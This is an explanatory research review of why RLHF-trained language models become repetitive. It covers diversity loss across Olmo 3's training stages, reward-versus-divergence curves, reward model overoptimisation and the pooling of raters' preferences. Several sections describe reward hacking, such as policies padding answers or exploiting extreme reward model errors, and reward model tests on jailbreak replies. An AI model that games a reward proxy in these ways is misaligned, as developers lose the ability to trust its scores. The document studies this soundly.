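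This is one reader's impression, as the title indicates, and it concerns style more than variety. A model could change direction halfway through every answer but do it the same way each time. If the impression is right, though, it counts against the simplest version of the view that combining goals makes models bland. On that view, prose should have become more generic since 2022, because developers have probably not reduced the number of things they reward.

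The measurements of finished assistants cannot isolate a cause in training, because the assistants had been through several kinds of training and none of the studies compared one with an otherwise identical model trained for a single goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that different models may resemble one another because they share data or learn from AI-written text, but do not settle on a cause.

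### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Researchers need versions of the same model from every stage of training to find out where variety disappears. Commercial developers rarely release these versions, but the Allen Institute for AI published them for Olmo 3, along with the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

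All of them start from the same base model. Two lines, "Think" and "Instruct", go through the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers; preference training with DPO; and reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. The "Think" models learn to reason at length before they answer, and the "Instruct" models learn to answer directly. For a third line, RL-Zero, the developers skipped the first two stages and used only reinforcement learning to train six models with different rewards.

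Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety in four ways:

- Variety of meaning: 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of all 120 pairs of answers. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing.
- Effective number of answers: a figure from 1 to 16, based on the same similarities. If the 16 answers formed two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between them, it would be 2.
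- Variety of wording: the number of different words and short phrases, adjusted for length.
- Logical variety: how often the answers contradict one another instead of implying one another.

The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring, so the scores cover only the final answers. The next table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over all tasks.

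| Line | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | 93% |

In the Think line, fine-tuning reduced the variety of answers by 62%, before training used any reward. Preference training then removed another 4 percentage points, and reinforcement learning restored about as much. In the Instruct line, fine-tuning reduced variety by 38%, preference training by another 23 points and reinforcement learning by 5 more. Across both lines, the effective number of distinct answers in a set of 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

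### Two teachers or many

The two lines reached similar levels in different ways, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to their training data. The Think model was trained on about 2.3 million answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The developers started the Instruct line's fine-tuning from the Think model after its own fine-tuning, rather than from the base model, so the comparison is not fully direct. At that point the Think model had only 38% of the original variety. The second round of fine-tuning raised this to 62%, so imitation restored variety here, as it did in Skobelev and colleagues' experiment.

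Preference training removed 23 points of variety in the Instruct line, more than a third of what the model had left. In the Think line it removed 4 points, about a tenth of what was left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the Think model having little variety left to lose. If so, the 4-point loss is weak evidence of how strongly preference training narrows a model that is still varied.

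Another possible cause was that the Think models reason before they answer. The researchers made these models skip the reasoning and concluded that this did not restore variety on any task. Their figures support this for contested values, where the finished model's variety hardly changed, and roughly for stories, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.25. But the variety of news summaries more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.22. The quality of the summaries fell steeply at the same time, so some of the regained variety may come from bad summaries.

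Losing variety does not always hurt the user, because some of a base model's variety comes from its many different wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. When the task was to follow exact formatting instructions, 83% of the narrowing remained. About 60% remained in mathematics. On one of the programming tests, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the variety lost on that test had consisted of errors.

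### Better stories that resemble one another

Nobody can filter stories for correctness in this way, and readers want variety most in stories. The base model's stories were its most varied outputs, with an effective number of nearly 7, while stories from the finished Think and Instruct models had about 2.6. The following table gives the variety of meaning at each stage.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
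|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| After preference training | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.202 |

By the end of fine-tuning, both lines had lost about half or slightly more of the base model's variety. The two later stages together removed another 8% of the original variety in the Think line and 14% in the Instruct line. Meanwhile, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The model used many different words to tell similar stories, so a test that measured only wording would have shown a large improvement.

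An AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as "better stories at the cost of formulaic variation". But the base model is easy to beat because it has never learned to follow a request and may stray from the prompt, which probably accounts for some of its variety. The high win rate shows that training made the stories better, but not that they had to become so similar. The judge also comes from the same family as some of the models that wrote the Instruct line's examples, so it may favor their style.

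The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, and the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. This is probably because their rewards had little to do with stories, so their writing barely changed.

This also limits what we can conclude from the average of 93%. The RL-Zero models kept their variety under rewards for things like mathematics, code and following instructions, which are very different from a reward learned from people's preferences. Even so, three of the six lost about half of their variety on a set of general requests, with their variety scores falling from 0.32 to between 0.16 and 0.18. They were also much less useful than the other models, answering 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

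### The order of the stages

Karouzos and colleagues studied models that others had already trained, so they could not change one thing at a time. The Think and Instruct lines differ in the source of their examples, their use of reasoning and the model from which fine-tuning began, and any of these could have affected their variety. The researchers claim only that the loss of variety correlates with the data, and they recommend experiments that change the data directly. Their results also cover only one family of models at one size.

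The order of training also affects how much each stage appears to remove. If fine-tuning and preference training would each remove the same half of a model's stories, whichever came first would appear responsible for the whole reduction, and the second would appear harmless. In Olmo 3, fine-tuning came first in both of the main lines. Preference training might have removed much more if the developers had applied it directly to the base model.

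RLHF usually follows fine-tuning, so its KL penalty normally keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version rather than the base model. If fine-tuning has already removed most of the variety in the model's outputs, the penalty helps keep them narrow.

OLMo 2, an earlier generation of the same family, shows a similar pattern on a different test. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures variety by having a base model read ten answers to the same prompt in turn. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive, whatever the answers have in common. Implausible text lowers the score, so gibberish does not count as variety. OLMo 2's score fell at every stage after the base model, through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Both studies therefore find that variety falls before any training on rewards, but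 their results differ for the last stage, reinforcement learning, where Olmo 3 Think regained a little variety in the other study.

### Why earlier work blamed RLHF

The best-known earlier study seemed to show that the reward makes models bland. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They used models with 7 billion parameters, took 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured variety of wording, meaning and logic. RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt and, on some measures, also made answers to different prompts more alike. But the RLHF models did better on kinds of prompt that they had not seen in training.

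This result is consistent with the one from Olmo 3. Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF against the fine-tuned model, so they did not count any variety already lost during fine-tuning. Their finding that RLHF reduces variety further resembles the result in the Instruct line, where preference training had a large effect on a model that still had variety to lose.

The fine-tuning data may also explain some of the difference. For the summaries, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 120,000 posts with summaries by Reddit users, who presumably wrote in many different ways. A model that imitates so many people may keep more of its variety until the reward stage than one that imitates two other models.

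*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates variety in the choice of the next token from variety in whole answers, and reports that fine-tuning and reward training affect the two differently. The commenter in the LessWrong dispute had suspected much the same. Researchers who measure different kinds of variety can therefore be right to name different stages at which models become repetitive.

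### Style at second hand

In the two main lines of Olmo 3, much of the variety disappeared before any reward could affect the model directly. Fine-tuning accounts for 38 of the 66 points lost in the finished Instruct model and for the entire net loss in the finished Think model. Combining rewards therefore cannot be the direct cause of most of the sameness in these models. The loss in later stages is only an upper limit on its contribution, because optimising a single reward would probably have narrowed the models too. Imitation alone can also narrow a model, as Dierking and colleagues found when they trained models on one-sided answers.

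Rewards may still have affected Olmo 3 indirectly, because other models wrote so many of its training examples. GPT-4, for instance, had been through RLHF before it supplied answers for the Instruct line. If combining several goals had made GPT-4's answers bland, Olmo 3 could have learned the blandness by imitating them, and it would show up as an effect of fine-tuning. Similarly, the instruction-following models that Kirk and colleagues tested learned from example answers by text-davinci-003, another RLHF model.

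Shared teacher models could also help explain why the phone-case adverts match, much as Gwern's note suggests for ChatGPT text online. But the teachers might themselves have become uniform because they were trained on too many goals, optimised too hard for a single reward, or trained on narrow examples.

An experiment could measure how much blandness comes from the fine-tuning examples and how much from the rewards. A developer would fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same prompts, using answers by many people for one copy and answers by a chatbot for the other. Any difference in the variety of the two copies' answers would then come from the examples. Training each copy further, first with one reward and then with several, would show how much blandness the rewards add.

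## What curves of reward against divergence show

Few researchers have tracked variety through training as Karouzos and colleagues did with Olmo 3. When training on rewards, developers more often record the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the starting model. Plotting one against the other shows how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. The same curves help to estimate how much less progress a policy makes on one goal when it is trained on others as well.

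### Reward and the square root of divergence

Bai and colleagues plotted these curves for the assistants they trained in 2022, with policies of seven sizes. Their KL penalty coefficient (β) was 0.001, so at a typical divergence of under 100 nats the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. For much of each run, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence. Under this relationship, a policy that gains 1 point of reward in its first 4 nats needs a total of 16 nats to gain 2 points and 36 nats to gain 3.

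They explain the relation by considering small changes to the policy. In the earlier two-answer example, where A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, raising A's share from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to the average reward and moves the policy 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60% adds 0.10, twice as much, but moves the policy 0.020 nats, four times as far. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change because it is smooth and has its minimum, zero, at the starting model. Reward grows in proportion to the change because the starting model has not yet been optimised for it, so reward has no minimum or maximum there. For small changes, the gain in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

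Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight lines that most of RLHF training involves only small changes. This is hard to believe for whole answers, but small changes to each token can add up to a very different answer. At 30 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about e^30, or ten trillion, times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the answer has 300 tokens, the average change is only 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token about 10% more likely.

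The researchers also guessed that the straight part of the curve might mark where training merely re-weights behaviour the model already had, while learning new skills would bend the line. If so, an RLHF model's starting model already gave bland answers, and training made them more common. The formula for the best policy gives this weak support, because it only multiplies starting probabilities, but an answer that the starting model would have given once in ten trillion attempts hardly counts as existing behaviour.

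A bolder guess was that the line marks the highest reward a policy can earn at a given divergence. When the same reward model scored policies of different sizes, their lines were roughly parallel, so a developer might be able to predict a large model's progress from a small one's.

All these rewards are scores from a reward model, and they can rise without any real improvement. To check for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. Reward models with more parameters were more robust.

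### Picking the best of many answers

Bai and colleagues noticed that their curves resembled those for a much simpler method, now usually called best-of-n sampling. The developer draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method can only re-weight existing behaviour, because the model itself never changes. Its divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

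The formula is exact if rewards vary continuously and no two answers have the same reward. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula gives an upper limit in more realistic cases.

Mroueh also proves that the guess about an upper bound is right, provided that extreme rewards are no more common under the starting model than on a bell curve. Then, for any policy,

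gain in average reward ≤ √(2 × σ² × KL)

where σ measures how widely the starting model's rewards spread. For rewards on a bell curve it is their standard deviation. No training algorithm can beat this limit. If extreme rewards are somewhat more common, the limit is higher and includes a term that grows in proportion to KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related limit on the gain in true reward when an imperfect reward model selects the answers.

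The next table compares best-of-n with the limit, for rewards on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

Best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found the same with real language models. They first derived an exact formula for the best policy's gain, which holds for any distribution of rewards:

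gain in average reward = β × (KL(policy ‖ start) + KL(start ‖ policy))

In the two-answer example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12. Their sum, 0.23, is how much the average reward rises when A's share goes from 50% to 73%. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal and Mroueh's limit becomes an equality. This is a second reason for the straight lines, and it holds even when the changes are large.

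Monteiro Paes and colleagues then estimated the limit for a model that summarises Reddit posts and for one that answers harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence, although at the highest divergences it needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt. DPO and two reinforcement learning algorithms fell substantially short of it, even in their best runs. Trained policies therefore move further from the starting model than their reward requires. Some of the extra movement could be changes in style that were not rewarded.

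### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used its "gold" scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies.

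The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. With d standing for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods. Without b, each formula would be the straight line that Bai and colleagues found, so b measures how quickly the proxy's errors bend the line down. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

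Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is always good, and the policy will then pad its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Padding makes prose generic, and a single reward is enough to cause it. Anthropic's early policies had two goals but over-optimised only harmlessness.

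### Rewards with extreme errors

Mroueh's limit can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Suppose a starting model produces a certain garbled string once in 10,000 answers, and the reward model gives that string 1,000 points and everything else about 0. A policy that produces the string 1% of the time and otherwise answers as before diverges from the starting model by less than 0.04 nats, yet its average reward is about 10 points higher.

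*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than on a bell curve, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence, while their answers are no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no ceiling.

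Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on random text and on text from a chat model to find out which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The square-root relation is therefore a reasonable guide to reward models like these, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

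### Curves from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found that over-optimisation is common but not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under general conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, so it may also rise or fall throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a case in which an inaccurate proxy does no harm. If the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer never lowers the true reward.

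Collecting new comparisons also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained a reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, restarting the policy from the same model each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, and the policy earned more reward at a given divergence, although later rounds helped less. Commercial developers also train in many rounds, so a curve from a single run may exaggerate over-optimisation in their models.

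Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and KL)

where M is the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds about ln M, moving further brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation.

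They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. These peaks rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Returns to data therefore diminish very quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

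### Sharing a fixed divergence between goals

These curves don't directly show what happens when one policy is trained for several goals, but the mathematics behind them can give an estimate. The calculation below is only an illustration. It assumes that the rewards are jointly Gaussian under the starting model, so each reward and every weighted sum of the rewards follows a bell curve. It also assumes that each reward has a standard deviation of 1 and that the policy is the best possible for its divergence, D.

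Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula for how much one reward rises when a developer trains on another. For jointly Gaussian rewards it reduces to

gain on a goal = covariance of that goal with the total ÷ β

and the divergence is

D = variance of the total ÷ (2β²)

Solving the second equation for β and substituting it into the first gives

gain on a goal = covariance with the total × √(2D ÷ variance of the total)

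With one goal, the covariance and the variance are both 1, so the gain is √(2D). With two equally weighted goals with correlation ρ, the covariance is 1 + ρ and the variance is 2 + 2ρ, so each goal gains √((1 + ρ)D). With n uncorrelated goals, the covariance is 1 and the variance is n, so each gains √(2D/n).

The table gives the gains at 8 nats, which is also the divergence of picking the best of about 8,100 answers.

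| Goals | Gain on each goal |
|---|---|
| One | 4.0 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Two, uncorrelated | 2.8 |
| Two, correlation −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Five, uncorrelated | 1.8 |
| Ten, uncorrelated | 1.3 |

Combining goals therefore reduces progress on each one, more so when the goals conflict. Total progress can still increase. The gains on two uncorrelated goals add up to 5.7, compared with 4 for one goal alone. To gain 4 on both, the policy would have to diverge by 16 nats, or 32 if the correlation were −0.5.

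The dilution also depends on what the developer holds fixed. At β = 0.25, a policy with one goal gains 4 and moves 8 nats. If the developer adds a second, uncorrelated goal and gives both a weight of 1, the policy gains 4 on each and moves 16 nats, so neither goal is diluted. If each goal has a weight of one half, the policy gains 2 on each and moves 4 nats. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) makes a similar point about a model that has to serve many different preferences. In such a model, each objective counts only as much as the preferences weight it, so the same β can restrain the model more or less than it would a model trained on one objective.

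Goals may also have to share a labelling budget, but this should matter much less than sharing a fixed divergence. Under the rule that Aouad and colleagues found, splitting 100,000 comparisons equally between five goals lowers √(ln M) by only 7%. Sharing a fixed divergence between five uncorrelated goals lowers the gain on each by 55%.

In practice, some goals are easier to combine than others. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) compared models trained only for accuracy, only for clarity and only for conciseness. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close together throughout training, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both. A developer could probably train for both accuracy and clarity without losing much of either, but conciseness would compete with them.

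The covariance rule of Lu and Jiang supports the same reasoning without assuming a bell curve, though only for small training steps. In one of their experiments, on following instructions, helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the combined score and did not improve, while following the user's constraints had a much larger covariance and did. They also note that covariances can change sign as the policy changes, so a goal may improve early in training and get worse later.

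### What dilution would do to style

The table applies the calculation to the earlier example, in which a developer rewards helpfulness, clarity, correctness and style equally. The first three have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The table shows the gains at 8 nats for two possible relations between style and the other three.

| Training | Gain on style, if uncorrelated with the others | Gain on style, if its correlation with each is −0.4 |
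|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All four goals | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| The other three, with no reward for style | 0 | −2.0 |

The first two rows fit Lambert's claim that it is hard for style to stand out among many rewards. Even when style conflicts with no other goal, it gains less than half of what it would gain alone, while each of the other three goals gains 3.0. The developer can correct this by changing the weights. If style is uncorrelated with the other goals, doubling its weight makes all four gain 2.5.

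A gain of 1.5 is still an improvement, since the average answer would have more style than about 93% of the starting model's answers. Dilution alone can slow progress on style, but it cannot make the prose worse than it was before training. The prose gets worse only if style conflicts with the other goals or the developer rewards a poor measure of style. If style does conflict with the other goals, leaving it out of the reward does far more damage than including it, so the remedy for bland prose in that case is to add style as an objective.

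### The same divergence, different prose

These gains are in reward model scores, so a gain in style is only as reliable as the model that scores it. KL divergence doesn't measure blandness either. Suppose a starting model gives a stock refusal to a certain prompt 10% of the time. A policy that always gives that refusal has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the starting model. Another policy might answer in a vivid new style that diverges by 0.1 nats per token, which adds up to 30 nats over 300 tokens. The vivid policy's divergence is about thirteen times as large, but most readers would find the policy that always refuses blander.

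Gao and colleagues make the same point about divergence in general. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting its reward, and a very small but well-aimed change can transform its behaviour. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model.

A small enough divergence protects variety. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of any kind of answer can change by at most √(KL ÷ 2). At 0.02 nats, for example, the share of answers with a given opening, opinion or plot can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules anything out. RLHF runs can go well beyond 2 nats.

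Two policies can also be at about the same point on the graph and still write differently. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared a new training algorithm with a standard one on summaries and on conversations from Anthropic's data. They varied the KL penalty and plotted each policy's final reward against its divergence. The two algorithms' curves were very similar, and so noisy that more divergence did not always mean more reward. Yet an AI judge preferred the new algorithm's answers at every penalty tested. The judge saw only 32 prompts for each comparison, so the size of the preference is uncertain. The researchers also did not measure whether the preferred answers were less bland.

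## Whether averaging raters, not goals, favours the safe answer

Developers fit each reward to the choices of many people who disagree. Lambert's complaint that companies tune models for the average user is partly about combining these choices. An answer that some raters love and others hate may lose to one that nobody minds, even when everyone is judging answers by the same goal. If so, some of the blandness that readers attribute to balancing goals comes from combining raters' preferences.

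### Admirers, critics and a safe answer

Suppose a model can answer the question "Was Napoleon a great man?" with an enthusiastic yes, a harsh no or a balanced survey of opinion. Half the raters admire Napoleon and score the yes 5, the survey 4 and the no 2. The other half are critics, who score the no 5, the survey 4 and the yes 2. When raters compare two answers, they choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they sometimes pick the one they like less.

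Admirers pick the survey over the yes 27% of the time and critics do so 88% of the time, for an average of 57.5%. The survey does equally well against the no, and raters overall choose the yes and the no equally often when comparing those two. A reward model fitted to these choices therefore scores the survey ln(57.5 ÷ 42.5), or 0.30, above each of the others. At β = 0.1, a policy that started with equal odds for all three answers ends up giving the survey about 91% of the time. Averaging determines which answer scores highest, and optimisation then amplifies its lead, as it does with any small gap in reward.

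The result depends on how highly people score their favourite. If each side gave its favourite 9 instead of 5, the survey would win only 44% of its contests, and its share would fall to about 5%. At the break-even score of 6, fans of a vivid answer gain as much from it as its opponents lose.

Pooling picks the answer with the higher average score in both cases. The survey averages 4, and each vivid answer averages 3.5 in the first case and 5.5 in the second. A developer who had to give everyone the same answer would be right to choose the survey in the first case. But strength of feeling counts only up to a point, because a rater can at most pick the favourite every time. Even if each side gave its favourite a score of 1,000, about 4% of the output would still be the survey.

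### A count of wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study reward models trained on data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the rewards rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to another from the set. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO produces the same ranking.

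In Siththaranjan and colleagues' model, raters always pick the answer they like more. The Borda count then amounts to turning each rater's scores into percentiles and averaging those, so an answer that is already a rater's favourite doesn't score higher if that rater comes to like it more. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the information matters enormously to the poorer minority.

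According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the Borda count rewards "breadth of acceptability", and critics have long objected that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Counting every pairwise win gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red comes first because nobody ranks it last, even though three of the five like blue best.

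Red wins only because green is an option, since blue beats red by three votes to two. An extra option can help the Napoleon survey in the same way. If raters always chose the answer they scored higher, the survey would win exactly half of its comparisons and tie with the yes and the no. Adding a dull answer that everyone scores 3 breaks the tie, because the survey always beats it, while the yes and the no each beat it only half the time. At β = 0.1, the survey then makes up about 99% of the output, although nobody's opinion of the original three answers has changed.

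Near-duplicate answers also affect the result, and language models produce many of them. If the five people compared red and green with four almost identical shades of blue, and chose between the shades at random, each shade would get 13.5 wins and red would get 13. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours.

How developers treat split votes can also change the winner. Many take a majority vote on each pair and discard the minority's choices. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. Blue, the majority's favourite, wins both of its contests by three to two and comes first. If the developer kept every vote from the same five people, the compromise would win instead.

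### When the hidden context is the goal

The theorem also applies to pooled goals. In Anthropic's pooled 2022 data, the hidden context is whether a comparison was about helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison separately and on both together. They then tested the models on pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into doing harm.

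| Training data | Scores the harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling the goals did not make the reward model cautious in every case, since it still favoured the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The test could not show a preference for compromise, because each pair contained only two extreme replies.

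The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the answer's score depends on hidden context. In one version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, but 53% when it covered both goals. The method can therefore detect that raters were judging different things, even if nobody recorded what each rater was judging.

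A developer can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. In the other version of the method, this rule reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the harmful reply scored higher, from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But like scoring an answer by its worst goal, the rule could favour middling prose where the hidden context is taste, so it would be better to keep it for dangerous requests.

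### How a majority takes over

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, study what happens after the reward model has picked a winner. They prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the best policy gives that answer with

new probability ∝ starting probability × p^(1/β)

The formula for the other answer is the same, with 1 − p in place of p. This is the earlier exponential formula written in terms of votes. If 80% of raters prefer one answer and both answers start out equally likely, the majority's answer makes up 99.9999% of the output at β = 0.1.

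Their opening example is an imaginary survey about the best way to reduce income inequality. Raising the minimum wage gets 55%, and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. Under their formula for questions with several answers, a model trained at β = 0.1 would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time. The model would be repetitive and ignore the preferences of nearly half the population, but it would hardly be hedging.

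Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which combines two quantities. One is entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over answers. The other is cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the policy's answers were under the starting model. The researchers give each its own weight and maximise

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

When α equals β, this is the ordinary objective. Raising α alone makes the policy more varied:

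new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

At α = 1, a policy with equal starting odds reproduces the raters' split, so 80% support gives 80% of the output. In the first Napoleon example, with β still at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the survey's share from 91% to 69%, and at α = 1 the share is 40%. The survey remains the most common answer throughout because the method changes the size of its lead without changing the order of the answers.

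To test the method, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared it with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature makes each choice of token more random and is the usual way to get more varied text. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety, and their method gave a better trade-off than DPO in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it beat every sampling technique they tried. Variety increased even though both goals stayed in the data.

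The extra variety also helped on the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions, where the new method outperformed standard DPO by 10% when the models had 128 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easier problems, and very high values of α reduced the quality of answers overall. Slocum and colleagues suggest that favouring the majority can be useful when the minority's choices are mistakes.

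### How often raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

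| Cause of disagreement | First dataset (MultiPref) | Second dataset (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |

People disagreed about style far more often than about whether the model should answer, so pooling raters' judgments is a more plausible cause of generic prose than of evasiveness.

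Some disagreement between raters is just inconsistency, so two people who choose differently may not have different tastes. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer as before only 68% of the time, or 74% if their original preference was strong. The test was small, but different raters also agreed 68% of the time in one of the RLHF projects that Korbak and colleagues cite.

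Readers of fiction agree even less. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters comparing stories agreed barely more often than chance. Yet one rater chose stories from reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another usually preferred the alternatives. The study's analysis suggests that the raters weighted the same qualities differently rather than judging at random. If a developer pooled such choices, most individual tastes would cancel out. Any small shared preference, such as one for familiar wording, could then decide which stories scored highest.

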